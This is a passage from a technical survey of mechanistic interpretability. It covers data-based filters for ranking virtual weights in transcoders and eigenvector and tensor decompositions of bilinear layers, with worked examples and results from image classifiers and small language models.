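Both scores correctly remove D. They also give E and A the same rank, because E has a quarter of A's weight but is four times as active. If all these events were ten times rarer, every ERA would fall by a factor of ten but the TWERA values would stay the same, so TWERA is better for comparing connections to common targets with connections to rare ones.

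Neither score distinguishes B from D. B is an important part of the mechanism, but it suppresses the target so well that the two are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that TWERA handles inhibition badly. They also found that many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA values, so the activation statistics determined the ranking as much as the weights did.

Still, ranking the game feature's connections by TWERA made many more of them interpretable. It kept the sensible ones from the original list, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee, and removed many unrelated ones.

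To see how common unused weights are, Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from the same model and ran about 150 million tokens through it. Many virtual weights joined features that were never active on the same token. This was true even of a significant proportion of the positive weights in the top 0.0001% by size. They call the result suggestive, since the sample may not have included text that activates both features. For large negative weights, a lack of joint activity is weaker evidence that the weight is unused, because strong inhibition can prevent the two features from being active together.

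Another way to reduce interference is to study fewer features. For addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining raw weights made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 excite features for answers ending in 5. Outside narrow tasks like this, they found the fixed connections mostly hard to understand, partly because they omit everything that passes through attention.

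More recent work tests whether TWERA can predict what a feature does. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both activate on the word "green" and promote similar output tokens. When they asked the model the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed its answer to red, but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature had strong TWERA connections to features for hexadecimal colour codes, so they asked for the hex value of green. Suppressing the second feature then changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

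They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be that one. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 with text examples alone, 0.381 with the TWERA connections added, and 0.355 with the tokens each feature promotes added as well. The connections helped more than the promoted tokens, but ten groups is a small sample and the predictions were still poor.

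### Scoring every connection in a small transformer

Turner and colleagues wanted to measure what the connections do in a real language model, so they trained a small one. It is a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, 256 dimensions and four attention heads, trained on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. It has no normalisation, so its virtual weights are exact matrix products that don't depend on a rescaling factor. They then trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on its MLP layer.

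The model's inputs are 4,096 possible tokens and 1,024 possible positions, and its outputs are the same 4,096 tokens. The connections among inputs, features and outputs form six families of weights.

| Connection | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to output token | 21.0 million |
| Current token or position to feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature to output token | 16.8 million |
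| Earlier or current token or position, through a head, to output token | 83.9 million |
| Earlier or current token or position, through a head, to feature | 83.9 million |
| Pair of tokens or positions to a head's attention score | 104.9 million |

That makes about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the number of parameters. Adding the transcoder's error on each token makes the expanded model reproduce the original exactly. Turner and colleagues leave this error out of their scores, so their results describe the connections in the transcoder version.

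The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model completes by predicting "E" after "IN". The output token with the largest direct weight from "IN" is "utions", but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data.

This example is especially convincing because it doesn't involve the transcoder. Tokens are the model's actual inputs and outputs, so badly chosen features can't explain the strange weight. The model predicts "E" because the direct route, attention and the MLP layer all give it a fairly high score, though none ranks it first. The top-ranked token is " Mrs" for the direct route, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP layer.

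Turner and colleagues give each weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's predictions would change without the weight:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a is the list of changes that the weight makes to the logits, and Var_p is the variance of those changes when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability p. This is an approximation, based on a quantity called Fisher information, to the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A weight that raised every logit equally would score 0, as it should. For a weight w from a source with activation s to a single output token j, the formula becomes

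effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)]

Suppose one weight is 3 and leads to a token with a probability of one in a million, while another is 1 and leads to a token with a probability of 0.2. When their source is active at 1, the larger weight has an effectiveness of about 0.0000045 and the smaller one has an effectiveness of 0.08, nearly 18,000 times as much. Similarly, "utions" has a large weight from "IN", but the other routes keep its probability so low that the weight is only about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from "IN".

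Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when the weight is removed. For a weight to one output token, it is

helpfulness = E[log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw × (1 if j is the correct token, otherwise 0)]

The first term is negative for any positive weight with an active source, since raising one token's logit takes probability away from the others. The second term is positive only when j is the correct token. Because "utions" is never correct after "IN", only the negative term remains, so the weight can only harm predictions on the training data.

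A weight's effectiveness does not determine whether its helpfulness is positive or negative. Suppose a weight of 1 raises a token's probability to 0.2. Its effectiveness is 0.08 regardless of how often the token is correct, but removing it raises the average loss by 0.065 if the token is correct 20% of the time and lowers the average loss by 0.035 if the token is correct only 10% of the time.

Effectiveness takes much less computation than helpfulness, though. For weights to output tokens, the average in the formula doesn't contain w, so one pass through the data gives the score of every weight. Turner and colleagues scored all 331 million weights on 537 million tokens. Helpfulness has an equally simple formula for weights to output tokens, but takes a lot of computation for other weights. Finding its sign also takes a lot of data, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others.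 Turner and colleagues measured helpfulness on samples of weights, using a billion tokens.

### Which weights turn out to matter

For the weights from "IN" to output tokens, size was only weakly related to helpfulness. Sorting by effectiveness instead of size put "T" first and "E" second, followed by other capitalised endings that make sense after "IN".

A feature's largest weights are sometimes very helpful. One feature for Chinese text, for example, has its largest weights onto the Chinese full stop and pieces of Chinese characters. But a feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages has its largest weights onto Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list, though some harmful weights remain among the effective ones.

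For example, a feature that activates on line breaks in blocks of code gets its largest positive weights from positions, but the effects of position almost cancel. Positions reach the feature directly and through attention, and when one contribution rises by 1, the other falls by about 0.99. What is left is never more than about 30% of the input the feature needs to activate, so it would be wrong to conclude from the weights that the feature counts how far into the text the model is.

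The weights from the current token are also counterintuitive. The weight from the line-break token is only weakly positive, and the strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens, such as spaces. Turner and colleagues found that the feature gets most of its input from attention to earlier code, such as "public" and ");". Line breaks and other whitespace receive similar amounts of this input, but the negative weights cancel it on other whitespace, so the feature activates only on line breaks. The line-break weight and the negative whitespace weights had the highest effectiveness and helpfulness.

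ERA would probably have missed the negative weights, because it ignores tokens on which the target is off. Turner and colleagues avoid this by recalculating the feature's activation without each weight:

change = f − JumpReLU(f_pre − sw)

where f is the feature's activation and f_pre its total input. In the toy example, when A and B are both active at 3, the target's total input is −1 and it is off. Without B's contribution of −6, the total would be 5 and the target would turn on. ERA gives B no credit on that token, whereas this formula gives a change of −5. Apart from this correction, Turner and colleagues found that effectiveness and expected attribution gave quite similar scores.

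To check whether these examples were typical, they measured helpfulness for 1,111 weights spread across the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective weights did almost nothing. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, and the weights at the very top were all helpful. Within each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Weight size did not separate helpful weights from harmful ones this consistently.

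The model's loss was still falling when training stopped. More training might have shrunk some of the harmful weights, though the dimensions would have remained just as crowded.

### How many connections are left?

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. The trained model has a loss of 3.38 nats per token, which is 4.94 lower than the 8.32 that results from assigning equal probability to all 4,096 tokens.

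| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) | Share of the 4.94 nats lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.00015 | Under 0.01% |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 | 0.2% |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 | 1.4% |

Removing the smallest weights first did much worse at every level. So effectiveness is a good guide to which weights can be removed, but even in the last row, 17 times as many weights remain as the original model has parameters. Keeping only 1% of the weights, roughly the original number of parameters, badly hurt the model's performance.

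A better score may not leave a shorter list. Turner and colleagues measured helpfulness directly on 7,765 random weights and found that 47.6% had a positive average, 12.7% had no effect, and the rest had a negative average. The 47.6% is partly noise, because a weight with no real effect is about as likely to have a positive measured average as a negative one. But even when they counted only weights whose confidence interval excluded zero, tens of percent were helpful, which amounts to tens of millions of connections in a one-layer model.

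Most of these connections help very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million, account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and that 13.6%, or about 45 million, account for 99%. These figures are sums of the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect. They are still more encouraging than the pruning results, since 8 million is less than three times the number of original parameters. But nobody has a way to find those 8 million without a lot of computation.

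In the same sample, the total harm from harmful weights was about a thirteenth of the total benefit from helpful ones. Interference therefore seems to be a much bigger problem for people reading the weights than for the model's performance.

Turner and colleagues conclude that filtering alone won't produce a short, readable description, and that the tokens and features they used are probably the wrong units. For example, if any of 1,000 tokens that end a word can come before any of 1,000 tokens that start one, writing this rule token by token takes a million helpful weights, which no filter should remove. Adding one unit that means "a word has just ended" reduces this to 2,000 weights. They also acknowledge that several of their transcoder features respond to more than one concept, and that the four attention heads probably do too.

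The result comes from one very small model, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones. The more general argument about units is that a useful connection can still be only one of a million that together implement a simple rule.

Researchers could instead train a model or transcoder to have few connections. But Turner and colleagues warn that a replication of one such method produced small, interpretable circuits that could misrepresent what the model was doing.

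### Choosing a filter

The right filter depends on the size of the model and on what the researcher wants to claim.

| Filter | Best use | Data used in these studies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | A first list of possible connections | None beyond training the transcoder | Includes large weights that are never used |
| Features active on one task | A narrow behaviour with inputs that are easy to list | 10,000 addition problems | Leaves out features that are active only elsewhere |
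| ERA or TWERA | Large models with too many connections to test | About 150 million tokens for the activity statistics of 1,000 features | Misses inhibition, and can rank tiny weights highly |
| Effectiveness | Small models, or weights to output tokens | 537 million tokens for all 331 million weights | Doesn't separate helpful from harmful |
| Helpfulness | The few connections on which a conclusion depends | 1 billion tokens for a sample of weights | Expensive, and averages over very different contexts |

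For a large model, it makes sense to rank positive connections by TWERA and examine large negative ones separately, because a TWERA of zero can mean either perfect suppression or no interaction. Researchers can then remove the few connections that matter most to their explanation and measure the loss. In a small model, effectiveness can replace TWERA and also accounts for inhibition.

These filters don't change the strength of a connection, but all of them except weight size use data to decide which connections to keep. A TWERA ranking therefore depends on the dataset, as do the concept circuits of Chen and colleagues. Reporting the virtual weight and the statistic separately, and naming the dataset, is clearer than calling their product input-independent.

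The filters are also less reliable for rare events. If two features are never active together in 150 million independently sampled tokens, the 95% upper bound on how often they are active together is still one in 50 million tokens. At that rate, a model might use the connection about 20 times in a billion tokens. The bound doesn't apply to text unlike the sample.

This matters most for anyone who wants to know how a model could fail. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network go wrong. Someone constructing such an input could look for a way to activate D without B. The weight of 4 would then activate the target, even though ERA, TWERA, effectiveness and helpfulness would all have scored that weight at zero. Olah and colleagues think interference weights probably matter less than useful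 ones for checking whether a model is aligned with human intentions, but they aren't fully convinced that interference weights can be safely ignored.

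## Decomposing a bilinear layer into eigenvectors

Researchers can decompose a bilinear layer's weights directly, without training a transcoder. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed analysing networks this way but ran no experiments. Pearce and colleagues developed the proposal into a method and tested it on image classifiers and small language models.

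Sharkey argues that a bilinear layer's output splits into separate contributions from pairs of input features, including each feature paired with itself. Ten active features give 55 terms, which a researcher can study one at a time. An ordinary MLP layer's output does not generally split this way.

### From three weight matrices to one

The layer computes P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)). Let w_a and v_a be the rows of W and V that belong to hidden unit a. The unit multiplies two dot products, which we can expand into products of pairs of input components:

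(w_a·x)(v_a·x) = Σ_i Σ_j W_ai V_aj x_i x_j

The matrix P then adds up the hidden units, giving unit a the weight P_ka in output k. The total coefficient of x_i x_j in output k is therefore

B_kij = Σ_a P_ka W_ai V_aj

These coefficients form the third-order bilinear tensor, an array with one index for the output and two for the pair of inputs.

A single coordinate of the output rarely means anything, so researchers choose a direction u instead, such as a token's unembedding vector. Adding up the tensor's slices with the weights u_k gives the interaction matrix for u:

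Q = Σ_k u_k B_k

output along u = xᵀQx

We can compute Q without building the whole tensor by using Q = WᵀDV, where D is a diagonal matrix with the entries of Pᵀu on its diagonal. For a stream of 512 dimensions, Q has about 262,000 entries, 512 times fewer than the tensor.

Since x_i x_j and x_j x_i are the same number, only the sum Q_ij + Q_ji affects the output xᵀQx. Pearce and colleagues therefore keep only the symmetric part of Q, ½(Q + Qᵀ). The part they discard, A = ½(Q − Qᵀ), adds nothing to the output. Because xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx. Since Aᵀ = −A, this is −xᵀAx, so xᵀAx must be zero for every input.

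Symmetrizing Q also removes the arbitrary choice of which weight matrix to call W and which to call V. Swapping them transposes Q, which leaves its symmetric part and the layer's output unchanged.

A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ_i and a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors e_i, each of length 1. If Q now stands for the symmetric version, the output is

xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (e_i·x)²

We take the dot product of the input with each eigenvector, square it, multiply it by the eigenvalue, and add up the results to get the output. No term mixes two eigenvectors, so each one contributes separately. Eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues can only raise the output, and those with negative eigenvalues can only lower it.

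### A gate made from two squares

Suppose a hidden unit has the weight vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1), so its output is 2x_1x_2. Its raw interaction matrix is [[0, 2], [0, 0]], and the symmetric part is

Q = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

This matrix has eigenvalue 1 with eigenvector (1, 1)/√2 and eigenvalue −1 with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2, so the output is ½(x_1 + x_2)² − ½(x_1 − x_2)².

| Input | Positive term | Negative term | Output |
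|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| (−1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

When only one input is active, the two terms cancel. One positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size therefore make a gate that needs both inputs. The gate also opens when both inputs are −1, because a bilinear layer without biases gives x and −x the same output.

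A single eigenvector, by contrast, can act much like the logical operation XOR, responding to either input but not to both together. If (1, −1)/√2 had an eigenvalue of 1 and all other eigenvalues were 0, the output would be 0.5 for (1, 0) and for (0, 1), but 0 for (1, 1).

A single hidden unit has at most two nonzero eigenvalues. If its weight vectors are w and v, these eigenvalues are ½(w·v + |w||v|) and ½(w·v − |w||v|), multiplied by the unit's weight in the output. But a layer usually has thousands of hidden units, and summing their contributions can give Q as many nonzero eigenvalues as the stream has dimensions. We have to look at trained models to find out whether a few of them dominate.

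If a few eigenvalues dominate, we can drop the other eigenvectors. Keeping the k eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the closest rank-k approximation to Q. However, this approximation doesn't always give the closest outputs on real inputs. An eigenvalue of 10 contributes only 0.1 on average if the average squared projection of the inputs onto its eigenvector is 0.01, while an eigenvalue of 1 contributes 1 if the average squared projection is 1. Because the ranking depends only on the weights, it can place a direction too high when real inputs have little component along it, just as a ranking of virtual weights can.

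We can include biases by appending a constant 1 to the input, which adds a row and a column to Q. Putting −1 in the new corner, where the constant multiplies itself, changes the gate's output to 2x_1x_2 − 1. The output is then positive for (1, 1) and negative for (1, 0), so the constant acts as a threshold. A linear term such as 3x_1 appears as 1.5 in each of the two entries that pair x_1 with the constant, and it allows the layer to treat x and −x differently. Pearce and colleagues report that training often doesn't make use of this flexibility and instead produces quadratic patterns that act as a constant.

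### Choosing a decomposition

The best way to take the tensor apart depends on which features the researcher already has.

If both input and output features are known, eigenvectors aren't necessary. The strength of the interaction between input features f and g is fᵀQg, where Q is the interaction matrix for the output feature. In the gate above, take f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). Feature f has a strength of 0 with itself, g has 2 with itself, and the two have 1 with each other. If f is active at 3 and g at 2, the output is

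(3² × 0) + (2² × 2) + 2 × (3 × 2 × 1) = 20

The last term counts twice because Q contains the pair in both orders. With SAE features, Pearce and colleagues use the output feature's encoder vector as u and the input features' decoder vectors as f and g. Their main dictionaries for a small language model have 2,048 features, so each output feature has about 2.1 million possible input pairs. But only 30 features are active on any token, so at most 465 pairs contribute.

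Tokens can also serve as known features, so no SAE is needed. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier version of the work, used this approach on a one-layer transformer trained on TinyStories. It looked at how pairs of tokens jointly promote a quotation mark, with the first token arriving through an attention head. For one head, 99 of the 100 largest weights paired a verb such as "say", "shout" or "whisper" with a comma or colon after it.

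If only the output features are known, the eigenvectors supply the input directions:

1. Choose the output direction u. It can also be the difference between two outputs, as Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bilinear Decomposition*, because a difference of symmetric matrices is symmetric too.
2. Compute Q and keep its symmetric part.
3. Find the eigenvectors and sort them by the size of their eigenvalues.
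4. Work out what the top eigenvectors respond to. In an image model, this may only require drawing them as pictures. In a language model, it usually requires a dictionary of input features or a search for the text that activates them most.
5. Recalculate the output from the top few eigenvectors and compare it with the full output.

If neither set of features is known, Pearce and colleagues use a higher-order singular value decomposition (HOSVD), which Sharkey had also suggested. They flatten the tensor into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, then apply an ordinary singular value decomposition. This gives a ranked list of output directions, each with its own interaction matrix, which they split into eigenvectors as before.

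They tried this on a classifier of handwritten digits. The most important output direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal line, mainly 5. The next one separated digits by the orientation of the top stroke. Lower-ranked directions were harder to describe, and the researchers found the results no easier to interpret than a separate decomposition for each digit. HOSVD is more attractive for a layer in the middle of a network, where there are no class labels to start from.

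### What image classifiers look for

Pearce and colleagues tested the eigenvectors on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Their classifiers have a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and an output layer. They compute eigenvectors for each class's output direction. Because the embedding is linear, they can draw each eigenvector as an image.

For the digit 5, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues are far from zero. The first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors are harder to interpret, but mostly respond to signs that the image isn't a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right.

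On Fashion-MNIST, the top eigenvectors detect edges in particular places, such as the gap between the legs of a pair of trousers. Each eigenvector can do this on its own because it behaves like an XOR, with positive weights on one side of the edge and negative weights on the other. An evenly bright area activates both sides, which cancel out, while an edge activates only one.

Looking at one eigenvector at a time can be misleading. In the earlier version of the work, the images that most activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responds to a horizontal line across the middle, which a 4 has and a 1 doesn't, so Pearce and colleagues expect it to cancel the effect. For one badly drawn 5, the positive eigenvectors supported 5, 6 and 8 about equally, and the model classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors suppressed 5 the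 least.

The top eigenvectors were fairly stable across models of the same size trained from different random starting points, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. If each training run had produced different eigenvectors, we could learn little from them about how such classifiers recognise digits. A few eigenvectors are also enough for nearly full accuracy. In the earlier version, keeping ten of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

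How readable the eigenvectors are depends on how the model was trained. Without regularisation, they put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, which are almost never part of a digit. Adding random noise during training removed these weights and raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Adding weight decay as well made the eigenvectors even cleaner but lowered accuracy to its original level. Two equally accurate models can therefore differ greatly in how readable their eigenvectors are.

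Pearce and colleagues write in their main text that noise reduces the number of important eigenvectors, but the measurements in their appendix show an increase. Weight decay did reduce the number. So noise seems to make each eigenvector simpler but leave more of them to read.

### Recovering a hidden rule

In the labelling puzzle, the classifier should output "True" if an image is similar to a particular picture of a 1 or to its negative, and "False" otherwise.

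Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the task and decomposed the difference between its "True" and "False" outputs. They found one large positive eigenvalue, and the rest were close to zero. Its eigenvector had positive weights where the target picture was bright and negative weights elsewhere.

A two-pixel example shows why one eigenvector is enough to detect both a target image and its negative. If the target is (1, 0), its negative is (0, 1). The eigenvector (1, −1)/√2 with an eigenvalue of 1 gives 0.5 for both images and 0 for (1, 1) and (0, 0). A negative bias then sets the threshold between "True" and "False".

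The smaller eigenvectors seemed to fit quirks of the training images, and they disappeared under stronger regularisation. One of them penalised diagonal strokes.

This is a good demonstration because the true rule was known and the method recovered it without using any images. But the rule is almost exactly a squared projection, the function a bilinear layer computes most naturally. A rule with several steps, or one that depends on three parts of the image at once, would have been a harder test.

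### Using eigenvectors to cause mistakes

If the eigenvectors describe what the model responds to, it should be possible to use them to make the model misclassify images. Pearce and colleagues used them to build masks, patterns that should make the model classify an image as a chosen digit when added to it. Building the masks required no training and no runs of the model.

Using an eigenvector itself as the mask could activate several digits at once, because eigenvectors for different digits can overlap. Suppose one eigenvector is (1, 0) and another, for a different digit, is (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to the input increases the projection onto the first by 1 and onto the second by 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) instead still increases the first projection by 1 but leaves the second unchanged, because (0.6 × 1) − (0.8 × 0.75) = 0. Pearce and colleagues used a pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the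 matrix inverse, to make this correction for the top ten positive eigenvectors.

The masks worked even on a model trained with noise. Masks for the digit 3 lowered accuracy much more than random rearrangements of the same pixels did, and the model more often mistook other digits for a 3. The masks didn't look like a 3, although the eigenvectors did.

A second set of masks exploited the artefacts in a model trained without regularisation. These masks also caused errors, though they changed only pixels near the edge of the image that were active in fewer than 1% of examples.

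This is causal evidence because the researchers changed the input and observed the effect. In a one-layer model, the formula already determines how a mask changes each class score, so the experiment mainly shows that the changes are large enough to alter decisions on real images. The edge masks are more interesting because the model's sensitivity to those pixels was found from the weights, and a filter that ranks directions by their activity on ordinary data would tend to miss it.

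### Language models and the negation circuit

The first language experiments used the one-layer TinyStories model. Pearce and colleagues decomposed the output direction for "swim" and found that the eigenvectors mostly captured grammar that applies to any verb. After they subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs, such as "run" and "climb", the eigenvectors were more specific. One positive eigenvector responded to sentences about aquatic animals, and a negative one responded to water that people don't swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths.

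The top positive eigenvector responded both to phrases like "love to", which a verb could follow, and to descriptions of people putting on clothes, where "swim" could begin "swimsuit". The researchers computed the eigenvectors from the weights, but had to identify their meanings from the text that activated them most strongly.

In deeper models, a layer's output goes to later layers as well as to the vocabulary, so unembedding vectors are less useful as output directions. Pearce and colleagues use SAE features instead. Their main example is a pair of layer 4 features in a six-layer TinyStories model that activate on words such as "not" and "never". The "not-good" feature promotes positive words like "good" and "nice", and the "not-bad" feature promotes negative words like "bad" and "sad". The two features' decoder vectors point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

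The strongest interactions for the not-good feature pair a negation feature with a feature that promotes negative words. Neither has much effect by itself, but together they activate the not-good feature, which promotes positive words. For example, if a story has been leading up to "bad" and the current word is "not", the circuit pushes the prediction towards "good".

The eigenvalues show the same gate as in the worked example. Two of them, 0.62 and −0.66, stand out from the rest. In an idealised version where each input feature lies exactly halfway between the two eigenvectors, one feature active at 1 would contribute ½ × (0.62 − 0.66) = −0.02, while both active at 1 would contribute 2 × 0.62 = 1.24.

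The two eigenvectors only approximate the real circuit. On tokens where the not-good feature is active, its activation has a correlation of 0.66 with the value calculated from the two eigenvectors, rising to 0.76 for large activations. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44% of the variance, so more than half comes from something else. Pearce and colleagues also say they cherry-picked this circuit, and they tested it by comparing activations rather than by removing parts of it. The example shows that a language model can contain a readable gate, but not how common such gates are.

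So they also measured how well a few eigenvectors approximate SAE features in general. They used the TinyStories model and two models trained on web text, with 12 and 16 layers, and took the features from about two thirds of the way through each model. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's activation. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75.

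This is much stronger evidence than one chosen circuit, and it is surprising that so few eigenvectors are enough in a model with hundreds of dimensions. But the correlations cover only tokens on which the feature is active, so they show that two eigenvectors can often predict how strongly a feature fires, but not whether it fires. That would be hard to predict from Q anyway, because these SAEs use TopK, so a feature's activity also depends on how it ranks against the others.

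### How much depends on the SAE

To see how much the results depend on the SAE that supplies the output directions, Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same layer of the 16-layer model, each for twice as long as the one before. They then approximated each SAE's features with two eigenvectors.

| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
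| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

All five cases used the same bilinear layer, and therefore the same tensor. Changing only the output directions more than tripled the mean correlation, so how simple a feature looks depends on the dictionary as well as the model.

A hopeful interpretation is that longer training moves the SAE's features towards directions that the layer really computes. This fits the steady improvement and the fact that SAE training doesn't reward simple interaction matrices. But the usual measures of SAE quality barely changed, so a researcher who relied on them could stop training early and wrongly conclude that the layer's computations were complicated. The correlation was also still rising in the longest run. Anyone using this method should measure the correlation at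 several training lengths before drawing conclusions about the model.

### When eigenvectors are the wrong units

Even with perfect output directions, the eigenvectors may not correspond to separate concepts. They have to be perpendicular, and concepts don't.

Suppose a layer detects two concepts with the directions f = (1, 0) and g = (0.6, 0.8), and its output is (f·x)² + (g·x)². The interaction matrix is

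Q = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]]

The matrix has eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4, with eigenvectors (2, 1)/√5 and (1, −2)/√5. These point along f + g and f − g, so neither is one of the concepts. The decomposition reproduces the output exactly for every input, but it splits the computation into the wrong parts.

Even when concepts are perpendicular, the eigenvectors may not match them. If the output is x_1² + x_2², both eigenvalues are 1, and any two perpendicular directions in the plane are valid eigenvectors, so the original two can't be identified from Q.

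Squaring also causes a problem, because one eigenvector can represent different things with its positive and negative weights. Pearce and colleagues saw this with the digit 1, where the two halves of an eigenvector matched 1s with different slants. They expect the problem to be worse in language models, where most features are inactive most of the time. Two features that never occur together can share an eigenvector without interfering.

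One alternative is to split the tensor into simple terms that don't have to be perpendicular. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, the canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition, which writes a tensor as a sum of terms, each a product of one vector per index. Under certain conditions the decomposition is unique apart from the order and scale of the terms, so it avoids the ambiguity caused by equal eigenvalues. But finding the smallest number of terms is computationally intractable in general, and a best approximation with a fixed number of terms may not exist.

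A bilinear layer is already in CP form, with one term for each hidden unit. If that decomposition were unique, the hidden units would be the layer's natural parts. The best-known sufficient condition for uniqueness doesn't cover a typical layer. With 512 input and output dimensions, it allows at most 767 terms, and the TinyStories model has 2,048 hidden units per layer.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, instead train an autoencoder whose features are small interaction matrices. In their composite version, each feature is a weighted sum of squared projections onto a few directions from a shared list. These directions don't have to be perpendicular, so in the example above, the list could contain both f and g. They use eigenvectors only afterwards, to look at the shape of each feature separately.

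They report that composite features reconstruct language-model activations more accurately than single squared projections. One feature in the language model Qwen 3.5 responds to years, and another responds positively to "for instance" and "for example" but negatively to "for" in other contexts. However, they picked these examples by hand. The method also learns from activations, so it describes what a model represents at some point in the network rather than how a layer computes it.

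In their experiments, autoencoders with different constraints learned different features that covered the same subspace of the input. The same could be true of a bilinear layer. In the example with f and g, the eigenvectors don't match the two concepts individually, but together they span the same plane. A researcher might therefore trust the space that the top eigenvectors span but be cautious about what each one means.

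### Later tests of the method

Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, extended the method to an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. The agent uses bilinear convolution layers, which apply the same weights to every small patch of an image. They removed all but the top eigenvector for each action in the fully connected layer near the output, and the agent still solved nearly every maze. This is good causal evidence, especially as many of the other eigenvalues were not small. Rigg also worked on the original method, so the study isn't an independent replication.

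They also report that two eigenvectors per output channel were enough in the convolution layers. This would be true whatever the agent had learned, because each channel is a single product of two linear maps. Like a single hidden unit, it has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, so two eigenvectors are always enough to reproduce its computation exactly.

In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026), an independent group, Nema, Sharma and colleagues, tested whether one part of a bilinear network's computation can be removed without damaging another. They trained networks on the sum of two interactions, one between inputs x_1 and x_2 and the other between x_2 and x_3. In the bilinear network, each active hidden unit specialised in one interaction. Removing the units for the first interaction eliminated nearly all of that interaction but preserved over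 90% of the network's performance on the second. In a ReLU network, most units served both interactions, and removing them damaged both.

The comparison favours the bilinear network because the task is a bilinear function, which a ReLU network can only approximate. Nema and colleagues used only tasks with a known algebraic structure, and they caution that the separation may not appear in less structured tasks. In a related test, networks with SwiGLU layers also kept two tasks separate, so the benefit may come from multiplication in general. If so, it could extend to existing language models, although the exact eigenvector formula still requires removing the gate.

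## Reading several bilinear layers and bilinear attention together

Eigenvectors describe one bilinear layer at a time, but a circuit in a language model usually runs through several layers and attention. A stack of bilinear layers can still be written exactly as a polynomial, because substituting one polynomial into another gives a polynomial, but its size makes it hard to work with.

### How the polynomial grows

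If one layer computes h_1 = x_1x_2 and h_2 = x_3x_4, and the next computes h_1h_2, the result is x_1x_2x_3x_4, which has degree four. Each additional layer doubles the degree, so L layers reach degree 2^L. The table shows the growth for a stream of 512 dimensions and layers with 2,048 hidden units.

| Layers | Degree | Entries in the full tensor | Weights in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 134 million | 3 million |
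| 2 | 4 | 35 trillion | 6 million |
| 3 | 8 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 9 million |

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) note in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* that a plain stack contains only terms of the highest degree, although real problems often depend on lower-degree ones. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues found a related limit in a single layer when they trained small bilinear networks to find the position of the second-largest of four numbers. Accuracy passed 90% when the numbers came from distributions that weren't symmetric about zero, but stayed near 50% or below when they were symmetric, because the network gives the same output for x and −x. Appending a constant 1 to each layer's input fixes both problems.

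### Computing with a tensor nobody writes out

A tensor network avoids storing the 35 trillion entries by keeping the small tensors and recording which indices they share. Joining two tensors along a shared index means multiplying matching entries and summing over that index. Tarasov and colleagues call this operation contraction, and matrix multiplication is its simplest case.

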